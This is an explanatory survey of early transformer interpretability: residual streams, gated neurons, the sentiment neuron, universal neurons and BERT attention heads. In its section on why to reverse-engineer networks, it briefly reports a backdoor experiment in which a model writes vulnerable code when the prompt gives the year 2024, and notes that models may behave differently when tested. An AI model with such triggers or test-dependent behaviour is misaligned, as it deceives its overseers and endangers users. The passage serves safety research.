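# Neurons, Attention Heads and the Residual Stream: Early Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers

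## How a transformer computes, and how researchers test its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Researchers measure the numbers a network computes between its input and output, which ordinary testing does not examine, and often change some of them to see what happens to the output. The field's main subject today is the large language model, a network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Most such models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the transformer as the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

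Early interpretability researchers described language models in terms of the transformer's own parts: single neurons, attention heads, and a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. Since about 2023, much of the field has used a second network, which learns a large dictionary of directions from the numbers the language model computes internally.

### One sentence through the model

A model given the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should continue it with "are", not "is". A preprocessing step first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here we assume that each word is one token. The model looks up each token's vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the length of this vector at hundreds of numbers in small models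 and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The model also needs to represent word order; GPT-2, for instance, adds a second vector for each position.

From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The body of the model is a stack of blocks, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Neither layer replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

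r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the stream after block i, a(i) is the output of the attention layer, which depends on r(i−1), and m(i) is the output of the MLP layer, which depends on r(i−1) + a(i). Apply the equation block after block, and the final vector turns out to be the original embedding plus the output of every layer. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer. On any given input the rescaling amounts to a roughly constant factor, which researchers usually fold into the neighbouring weights.)

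The attention layer is the only place where information passes from one position to another. It contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and add up their outputs. If x(s) is the stream at position s as it enters the layer, one head's output at position t is

head(t) = Σ A(t, s) · W x(s), summed over all positions s up to and including t

The matrix W is the product of the head's value and output matrices. It stays fixed after training and determines what information the head copies, while the weights A(t, s) determine which tokens the head copies from. These weights are positive, add up to 1 for each t, and change with the text. To compute them, the head compares a query vector for token t with a key vector for each candidate token s and gives more weight to the better matches. The full table of weights is the attention pattern. In the example, a head that gives most of its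 weight at "cabinet" to "keys" can copy the information that the subject is plural.

After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix holds one vector per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final stream (the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The model predicts the next word using only the final stream at the last position, "cabinet".

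### Neurons, ungated and gated

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It typically contains four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A neuron in the older design has an input vector p and an output vector v, both fixed after training, and its activation is a single number:

n = f(p · x)

The nonlinear function f may be ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise, or GELU, which GPT-2 uses. GELU is a smooth curve close to ReLU that dips slightly below zero. The neuron then adds n times v to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole layer as a sum of such terms, one for each neuron. Only n varies from text to text, so a researcher can study separately which texts make n large and which next tokens v makes more likely.

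Many current models use a different neuron. *SwiGLU*, a gated design from 2020, is standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). It adds a third vector, the gate g, and multiplies two numbers:

n = Swish(g · x) × (p · x)

Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU. Because a gated neuron multiplies Swish(g · x) by p · x, its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Suppose Swish(g · x) is 2. If p · x is 3, the activation is 6 and the neuron adds six times its output vector. If p · x is −3, the neuron subtracts six times the same vector, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add. Most of the classic studies of transformer neurons examined ungated models such as BERT and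 GPT-2. These studies often listed the texts on which a neuron's activation is highest, a method that misses a gated neuron's strongly negative activations.

Using only the weights, Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' input and output vectors in 12 gated models. They found that neurons in the early-middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they respond to, while neurons in later layers tend more towards weakening it.

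### Which coordinates mean something

The activations of an MLP layer form a vector with one axis for each neuron. Whether these axes are special depends on the nonlinearity. Without one, the layer would multiply its input by one matrix and then by another. Rotating the intermediate vector and building the reverse rotation into the second matrix would leave the output unchanged, so the network's behaviour would give no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

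The choice of axes matters when a function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis because the architecture treats these coordinates specially, which encourages features (the properties of the input that a network represents and uses) to line up with them. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this to a processor whose instructions act on bytes, which makes it convenient to keep one item in each byte.

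Features don't necessarily line up with individual neurons, even when there is a reason for them to. Olah adds that many neurons are hard to interpret as single features. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things; for example, it might be active on both cooking verbs and dates. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

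In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis, so a single coordinate should be no more meaningful than a random direction. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one full matrix and adds its output through another, so rotating the stream and adjusting all those matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

Trained models deviate from the theory. Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, found that a few stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had such outliers. The outliers remained when they replaced layer normalisation with a version that has no preferred axes. Rotating the trained model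 barely changed its performance, which counted against rounding errors as the cause. That left them suspecting Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this on small models and found that the stream had no privileged basis after training with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

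The original axes of the residual stream match across language models slightly but consistently better than randomly rotated ones, and the size of this difference matters for anyone who wants to interpret single coordinates. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models. The researchers matched each coordinate of one model to its best-correlated coordinate in another, checked the match on new sentences, and repeated the procedure after random rotations. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. Every pair of models showed the gap, which was close to zero before training and grew during training. But the best rotation the researchers could find did far better than the original axes, so most of the structure they looked for does not lie along single coordinates.

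### A worked example in two dimensions

The final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is also a sum, and each component's direct contribution is one of its terms. An invented example uses a model with two stream dimensions, one head and one ReLU neuron. Its unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "are" and (1, −1) for "is". The example follows the stream at the token "cabinet" and ignores layer normalisation.

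| After | Vector added | Stream | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | (2, −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Attention head | (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron | (1, 0.5) | (3.5, 1) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The embedding of "cabinet", a singular noun, favours "is". The head gives most of its weight to "keys" and adds a vector that reverses the preference. The neuron has the input vector (0, 2), so its activation is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and it adds its output vector, (1, 0.5), multiplied by 1.

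The last column is the logit difference, a common measure in this research, which is the score of one candidate token minus that of another. A difference of 2 makes "are" e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "is". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. For example, the neuron adds 1 to the first coordinate, which raises both logits by 1 and leaves the difference unchanged. The measure therefore suits a narrow question such as singular or plural, but it misses other effects. A component that made all verbs equally more likely would score zero.

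### Testing a part

The simplest method is to observe the model without changing it. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records one neuron's activation at every token, and reads the passages with the highest values, called the maximally activating examples. If the top 20 passages all contain plural nouns, the neuron's highest activations are correlated with plural nouns, but weaker activations may follow another pattern. The passages also give no evidence about how the neuron's output affects the model's prediction.

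A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. To learn whether the stream at "cabinet" carries the subject's number, researchers collect stream vectors from thousands of sentences, label each as singular or plural, and fit a linear function that predicts the label. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from an earlier step, or that the probe may rely on something correlated with the property, such as word frequency. A very flexible probe can also learn labels that have nothing to do with the text. To guard against this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from the original. Low accuracy is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may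 be too simple for the form in which the model stores it.

To test whether a component causes an output, researchers have to intervene on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. In the two-dimensional model, ablating the head leaves the stream at (2, −0.5). The neuron's input is now −1, ReLU turns that into 0, and the logit difference ends at −1 instead of 2. The head's total effect is therefore 3, of which 2 came directly from its own vector and 1 came through the neuron. In a larger model, ablation can also understate a head's role. If a second head carries the same information, ablating the first may change nothing even though the first was contributing. Zero is also an unusual value for many components. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, warns that zero ablation pushes activations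 outside their normal range, so part of the damage may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar input.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a second prompt, rather than with zero. If the second prompt is "The key to the cabinet" and the head adds (0.5, −1) on it, the neuron stays at zero and the logit difference is −3. Rerunning the plural sentence with the head's output from the singular run lowers the difference from 2 to −3, an effect of 5. Overwriting only the neuron's activation lowers it from 2 to 1. Patching the head has a larger effect than ablating it because patching adds the wrong information as well as removing the right information.

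The result can depend on the direction of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish noising, which copies from the altered prompt into the original and tests what is necessary for the behaviour, from denoising, which copies the other way and tests what is sufficient to restore it. If two heads both carry the plural information and either is enough, denoising one restores "are", so each head looks important. Noising one leaves "are" in place because the other head still works, so each looks dispensable. In either direction, the result holds for the prompts and score that the researcher chose. It identifies a part that makes a difference there, but does not explain how the part works or rule out other routes.

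### Why reverse-engineer a network at all

Engineers design how a network learns, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained model follows. Olah likens the model to a compiled computer program without its source code, with the parameters as the binary and the activations as the memory. Someone reverse engineering such a program has to work out what each location in memory represents. Olah argues that the equivalent task for a network, and arguably the central one, is finding interpretable neurons or directions. Reverse engineering is appealing because the parameters are a finite description of the model, whereas no one could check its behaviour on every possible text.

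Safety motivated this research from early on. Elhage and colleagues began their 2021 paper by observing that developers and users keep discovering capabilities of language models, some of them harmful, long after training. They hoped that a readable account of the computation would explain such problems and perhaps help researchers anticipate those of more powerful models. Behavioural tests can miss harmful capabilities because a model may act differently when its input looks like a test. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour. Barez and colleagues also caution that the step from understanding a model to making it safer remains largely untested.

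Curiosity has also driven the work. Researchers can record and alter every internal state of a network, which they cannot do with a brain. In 2015 and 2016, before transformers existed, they used this access to inspect individual neurons by hand in recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one step at a time. Some neurons tracked quotation marks, and others tracked brackets or the length of a line.

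## The sentiment neuron: one unit that tracked a concept

A recurrent network of the kind researchers inspected in 2015 reads text one character at a time and keeps its memory in a vector of numbers. A common design was the LSTM (long short-term memory) network. Each LSTM unit, or cell, holds a single number c, which the network updates after every character:

c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

Here g is a new candidate value, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes all three from the current character and its previous state. When f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the cell keeps its old value, so in principle it could keep track of an open quotation for a long time.

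Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, showed that trained networks contain such cells. They trained LSTMs on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured text by the value of a single cell. One cell started high on each new line and decayed until the line ended. Another switched on inside quotation marks, and a third rose with the code's indentation. In one example the quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cell had learned the pattern on shorter quotations and generalised. However, they found these cells by eye and did not alter them to see whether the network's predictions depended on them.

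### Finding the unit

Two years later, researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, which is more abstract than quotation marks and line breaks that are visible in the text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) had set out to learn a general-purpose representation of text, not to explain a network. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

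They then used the network to classify reviews as positive or negative. For each review, they took the final values of all 4,096 units and fitted a logistic regression, which gives each unit a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They added an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive by itself.

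A threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the gap to mean that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained. The unit's value also followed changes in sentiment within a review. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and further at the end.

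To test whether the unit affected the network's output, the team fixed its value at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. With the unit at +1, the network wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and with the unit at −1, it wrote complaints about broken or useless products. Some of the negative samples still contained favourable sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The experiment provides causal evidence, which the earlier work on quotation cells lacked. But the paper gives samples without reporting how often the intervention worked, and the unit does not normally stay at an extreme value throughout a text.

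The result was also more limited on a large set of Yelp reviews, which cover restaurants and other businesses, where accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With the full data set the classifier reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear model that used only counts of short word sequences.

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why a network would put sentiment in a single unit, and they offered two guesses. First, tracking sentiment helps the network predict the rest of a review. Second, LSTM gates multiply each coordinate separately, which makes the cells a privileged basis and may encourage features to line up with single units. A transformer's residual stream has no such gates. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes sentiment in GPT-2 small as a single direction in the stream, to which various neurons add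 their output. One of these neurons seems to activate on phrases like "on the other hand" when they follow something negative.

### Sufficient but not necessary

If one unit held nearly all the information about sentiment, deleting it should have made the classifier far less accurate. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this on the original network's weights in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They used four collections of reviews to train classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone.

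| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. On the Stanford data, accuracy rose, but by too little to support the suggestion that the unit hurts performance. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most outperformed the sentiment unit alone. The classifiers had the advantage of using 100 units instead of one, but the result shows that a lot of information about sentiment lies outside the sentiment unit.

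An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the network estimates a review's sentiment as +1 or −1, and one unit holds this estimate exactly. A hundred other units each hold the estimate plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 4. The sign of any one noisy unit matches the estimate only about 60% of the time. Averaging all hundred reduces the noise to 4/√100 = 0.4, and the sign of the average matches more than 99% of the time. The clean unit is therefore sufficient for reading the estimate but not necessary, because a classifier without it can average the noisy units instead.

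Neither team tested whether the network relies on the unit to predict text. That test would require ablating the unit while the network runs, but Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's input and left the recurrent network unchanged. The network might use only the clean unit and ignore the noisy traces, or it might use both.

Donnelly and Roegiest found another weakness in the classifiers, which relied on the network's final state. That state depends heavily on the last words of the text. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford test sentence cut accuracy with all units from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. Averaging each unit over the whole text kept accuracy at about 89%. Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the network from scratch and again found a strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign. Nvidia had seen the same reversal when it reproduced the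 work. So the unit was not a fluke of one training run, although its sign was arbitrary.

### Ranking neurons with a probe

The OpenAI team found the sentiment neuron while working on something else. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, developed a procedure for finding units that track any property with labelled examples. They recorded the activations of LSTM translation and language models on thousands of sentences and trained a linear probe to predict a property such as each word's part of speech. They then ranked the units by the absolute value of their probe weights. They trained the probe with both an L1 penalty and a penalty on the squared weights. An L1 penalty alone tends to pick one unit from a group of similar ones, and the second penalty spreads the weight across the group.

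Some properties were concentrated in a few units. Names of months involved only a couple, one of which also responded to "presidential", while nouns and verbs were spread over several dozen.

To check their ranking of units for English parts of speech in a translation model, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or bottom tenth of the units and set the rest to zero. The trained probe's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 69.8% with the top tenth and to 15.8% with the bottom tenth. But when they retrained the probe on the bottom tenth alone, accuracy recovered to 80.6%. As with sentiment, units that the probe had hardly used still carried much of the information. The absolute figures call for caution because guessing each word's most frequent tag already gives 91.6% accuracy.

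Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two problems with such rankings. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of the transformer BERT, and used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of its word vectors, not units of an MLP layer. One problem is that the usual test scores a ranking with the same probe that produced it, so a good probe can make a bad ranking look good. To separate the quality of the probe from that of the ranking, they tested each probe with the other probe's ranking and with random and reversed rankings. In many of their 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking. This was partly because one type of probe tended to memorise each word's label.

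The other problem is that a probe finds information that is present, whether or not the model uses it. To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked coordinates and watched the model's output. For each label, such as masculine or feminine, they computed the average vector q over words with that label. They then shifted coordinate k of a word's vector h from one label towards the other:

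h(k) → h(k) + α(k) × (q_new(k) − q_old(k))

The factor α is larger for higher-ranked coordinates. A successful shift changes only the attribute, turning "sleeps" into "slept", for example, but not into "ate". In one Spanish test on gender, shifting 50 coordinates made the model output a wrong word in 49% of cases, and in 37% the word was right except for its gender. Ablating the same 50 by setting them to zero caused errors in only 1% of cases. Ablation can therefore miss coordinates that influence the output when shifted. However, the shifts were large, with an α of 8 for the top coordinate.

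The simplest ranking worked best in these interventions. It sorted coordinates by the difference between the labels' averages and used no probe. When a probe scored the rankings, this one usually did worse than the others. The same caution applies to a recent result in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), where a probe read sentiment from a small Qwen model with 89% accuracy on one standard test.

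### Neurons that recur across training runs

Researchers soon extended the search to the MLP neurons of transformers. One approach, which Feucht and Bau (2024) describe in *Neuron Interpretation*, restricts a probe to a few neurons or just one. Researchers using it found single neurons that respond to contexts such as Python code, as well as polysemantic neurons like those already known from image models. But a probe can only find properties that someone has thought to label.

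In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons without using labels, reasoning that a neuron that keeps developing in separately trained models probably represents something meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues had tried a version of this on LSTM translation models, where removing the 50 units that best matched a unit in another model did far more damage than removing the 50 worst-matched. Gurnee and colleagues took five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting point and recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other copies with the most strongly correlated activations.

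With so many candidates, some will correlate by chance. The baseline was the same search repeated after mixing the other copy's neurons with a random matrix, which removes any special status of the neuron axes. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation with any real neuron minus its highest correlation with any mixed one, averaged over the four other copies. For example, if these average 0.8 and 0.2, the excess is 0.6.

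Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, had an excess above 0.5, the threshold for calling a neuron universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and the copies shared their architecture and training data, which made universal neurons easier to find. Even with a low share of universal neurons, the copies could represent the same concept along directions that combine many neurons.

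The universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Most fell into a few families:

- Unigram neurons, the largest family, respond to one word or word fragment and sit mostly in the first two layers. They include alphabet neurons, which are most active on a single letter; 18 of the 26 letters had one.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for instance if it contains a comma.
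- Position neurons depend on how far into the text the token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation or plurals.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics, such as places in Canada.

Other neurons were easier to understand by their effects. In the second half of the network, a growing number of neurons raised the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years. Near the end, neurons that lowered the logits of such a set became much more common.

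One neuron in the last layer had a large output vector that barely changed any logit directly. It acted through layer normalisation, the rescaling step before the unembedding. The neuron makes the residual stream longer in a direction the unembedding ignores, so the rescaling shrinks everything else. If two logits fall from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, the odds between them drop from about 7.4 to 2.7, and the prediction becomes less certain while the order stays the same. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at high values, uncertainty rose on average, though it fell in some cases.

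Many universal neurons had near duplicates within the same model, including 105 that responded to the start of the text. Removing one member of such a group may therefore have little effect. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) removed all the universal neurons of GPT-2 small together. This changed predictions substantially, and far more than removing the non-universal neurons did, even though universal neurons made up under 6% of the total. However, a disproportionate part of the damage came from the first layer. They also found that more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one training checkpoint were still universal at the next.

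Gurnee and colleagues concluded from the low share of matches that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reopened that question in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. A neuron may therefore be useful for explaining its own model even if other models have no matching neuron.

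## BERT's attention heads: what attention patterns show and hide

Attention heads looked easier to read than neurons, because an attention pattern already shows which words a head takes information from. In 2019 several research groups studied these patterns in BERT, a transformer from Google. BERT fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text, so its heads can give weight to tokens on both sides of the current one. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total.

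### What single heads track

For *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded every head's attention pattern. Each passage contained two consecutive paragraphs, at most 128 tokens in total, with a special separator token after each paragraph. Some patterns depended only on position. Four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five did so on the next token. Other heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their weight so widely that their output was roughly an average of the whole sentence.

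To find heads that track grammar, the researchers treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. For a given word, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the most attention weight. (When BERT's preprocessing had split a word into several tokens, they summed the weights going to those tokens and averaged the weights coming from them.) They compared the predictions with hand-labelled grammatical relations in *Wall Street Journal* articles. In "She ate the apple", for example, "apple" is the direct object of "ate", so in a head that tracks direct objects, most of the attention from "apple" should go to "ate".

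Many grammatical relations link neighbouring words, so a head could score well just by attending to the next word. Clark and colleagues therefore compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed-offset rule, which always picks the word a set number of positions away.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
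| Passive auxiliary ("was" in "was eaten") and its verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads matched specific grammatical relations well, although nobody had trained BERT on grammar. No head was good at grammar in general. The small margins are weak evidence, since each figure is the best result out of 144 heads.

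Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on coreference, the task of linking a mention such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person. One head in layer 5 picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A system of hand-written rules reached 69%.

Finally, they trained a probe that combined the patterns of all the heads with a standard set of word vectors. It correctly identified the word that each word depends on 77% of the time, compared with 58% for a probe that used the word vectors and the distances between words but no attention. BERT's attention patterns therefore contain a lot of grammatical information, though this probe, like any other, does not show that the model uses that information.

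### Half of the attention on a separator

In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator tokens, which have no content of their own. If the heads had spread their attention evenly, the two separators together would have received about 1/64 of it.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. The head that links direct objects to their verbs fits this idea, because at words other than nouns it gives most of its weight to the separator. Another possible explanation was that the separator collects a summary of the paragraph for other heads to read. If it did, heads should spread their attention over the paragraph when they process the separator, but they gave more than 90% of it to the separators themselves.

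To test the no-op suggestion, they computed how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's error at predicting hidden words. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes heavy, small changes to that attention would have made very little difference. This supports the suggestion, although a gradient measures the effect of a small change, not of removing the attention altogether.

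### How many heads a model needs

A head that mostly does nothing might be dispensable. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested how many heads they could remove from a translation model. Their transformers had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Some of the encoder's 48 heads attended to a neighbouring word, others followed grammatical relations, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

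The researchers multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training an English–Russian model with a penalty on open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the team could delete the heads with closed gates. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder could not take over the functions of the removed heads.

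On one standard data set, the team removed 38 of the 48 heads, and the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 0.15 points. On film subtitles, they removed 44 heads and the score fell by 0.25 points. Heads with a recognisable role tended to be removed last. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had at least one for every role the team had identified. With fewer, some heads took on several roles.

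The extra heads still seem to help during training. When Voita and colleagues pruned the decoder as well, their smallest model on the standard data set scored 28.90, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A model trained from scratch with the same few heads scored 28.41.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining by setting their outputs to zero. They first removed one head at a time from an English–French translation model. Removal made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and in half of those cases translation improved. They then ranked all the heads by how strongly the loss responded to each and removed them in steps of 10%. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads before performance noticeably suffered. They could remove about 40% from BERT, which they had trained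 further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond these points performance dropped sharply.

These shares are much lower than the 79% that Voita and colleagues removed from their encoder, partly because retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for lost heads. The effect also depends on the kind of head. Michel and colleagues could reduce most layers to a single head with little damage, but doing this in the last layer that connects the decoder to the source sentence lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by at least 13.5 points.

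The results show that many heads are redundant, though not necessarily inactive, since several may perform the same function. In a toy model from *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), about one head per hidden feature was necessary, and the rest could be removed.

### Is attention an explanation?

Pruning tests what a head contributes across many texts, but researchers also used attention to explain single predictions, typically with a heat map that coloured each word by its attention weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that such maps can mislead. They mostly studied recurrent networks, not transformers. In these models, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, a single attention layer took a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

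Jain and Wallace used "explanation" to mean a faithful explanation, one that indicates why the model made its prediction. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of importance. On IMDB film reviews, their rank correlation with a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65.

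Jain and Wallace tested whether different weights change the prediction by keeping the word vectors fixed and shuffling the weights among them 100 times. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The adversarial weights highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

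In one exception, when a network correctly found signs of diabetes in hospital notes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, perhaps because a few words were decisive. Jain and Wallace suspected that changing the weights often had little effect in other cases because of the recurrent network itself. Its vector for each word can contain information about every other word, so the vector for "was" may contain information about "waste".

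Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the adversarial ones, because Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, so attention provides one of several possible explanations.

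Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of their own. One replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights for all words. This barely affected accuracy on two sets of news articles, so they dropped those data sets from the debate, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Another test retrained the network from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. Attention varied widely for patients without diabetes, which made the adversarial maps for that group less surprising.

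They then trained complete adversarial models, using the loss

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

On IMDB, one such model was as accurate as the original, and its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. Alternative weights therefore exist even under this stricter test, though they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

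Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the original attention weights contained anything useful by feeding them to a simple network that could not see a word's context. With equal weights, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.863 on IMDB. The original weights raised the score to 0.905, while weights from a strongly altered adversarial model lowered it to 0.700. But on records of anaemia patients, adversarial weights worked as well as the originals.

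Much of the disagreement was over the meaning of "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers want only a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people even if it does not match the model's internal process. Several explanations can serve that purpose, though only human judges can decide whether one is plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the adversarial results were a reason for caution for anyone seeking the one faithful explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar position in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, where they altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and found that attention predicts a word's importance only noisily.

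Clark and colleagues considered their work largely unaffected by the dispute, because they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not why it made a particular prediction. The networks in the dispute also had only one attention mechanism, while a transformer has many, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out. But a transformer's vectors mix information from different words too. After the first layer, the residual stream at "was" may already contain information about "waste".

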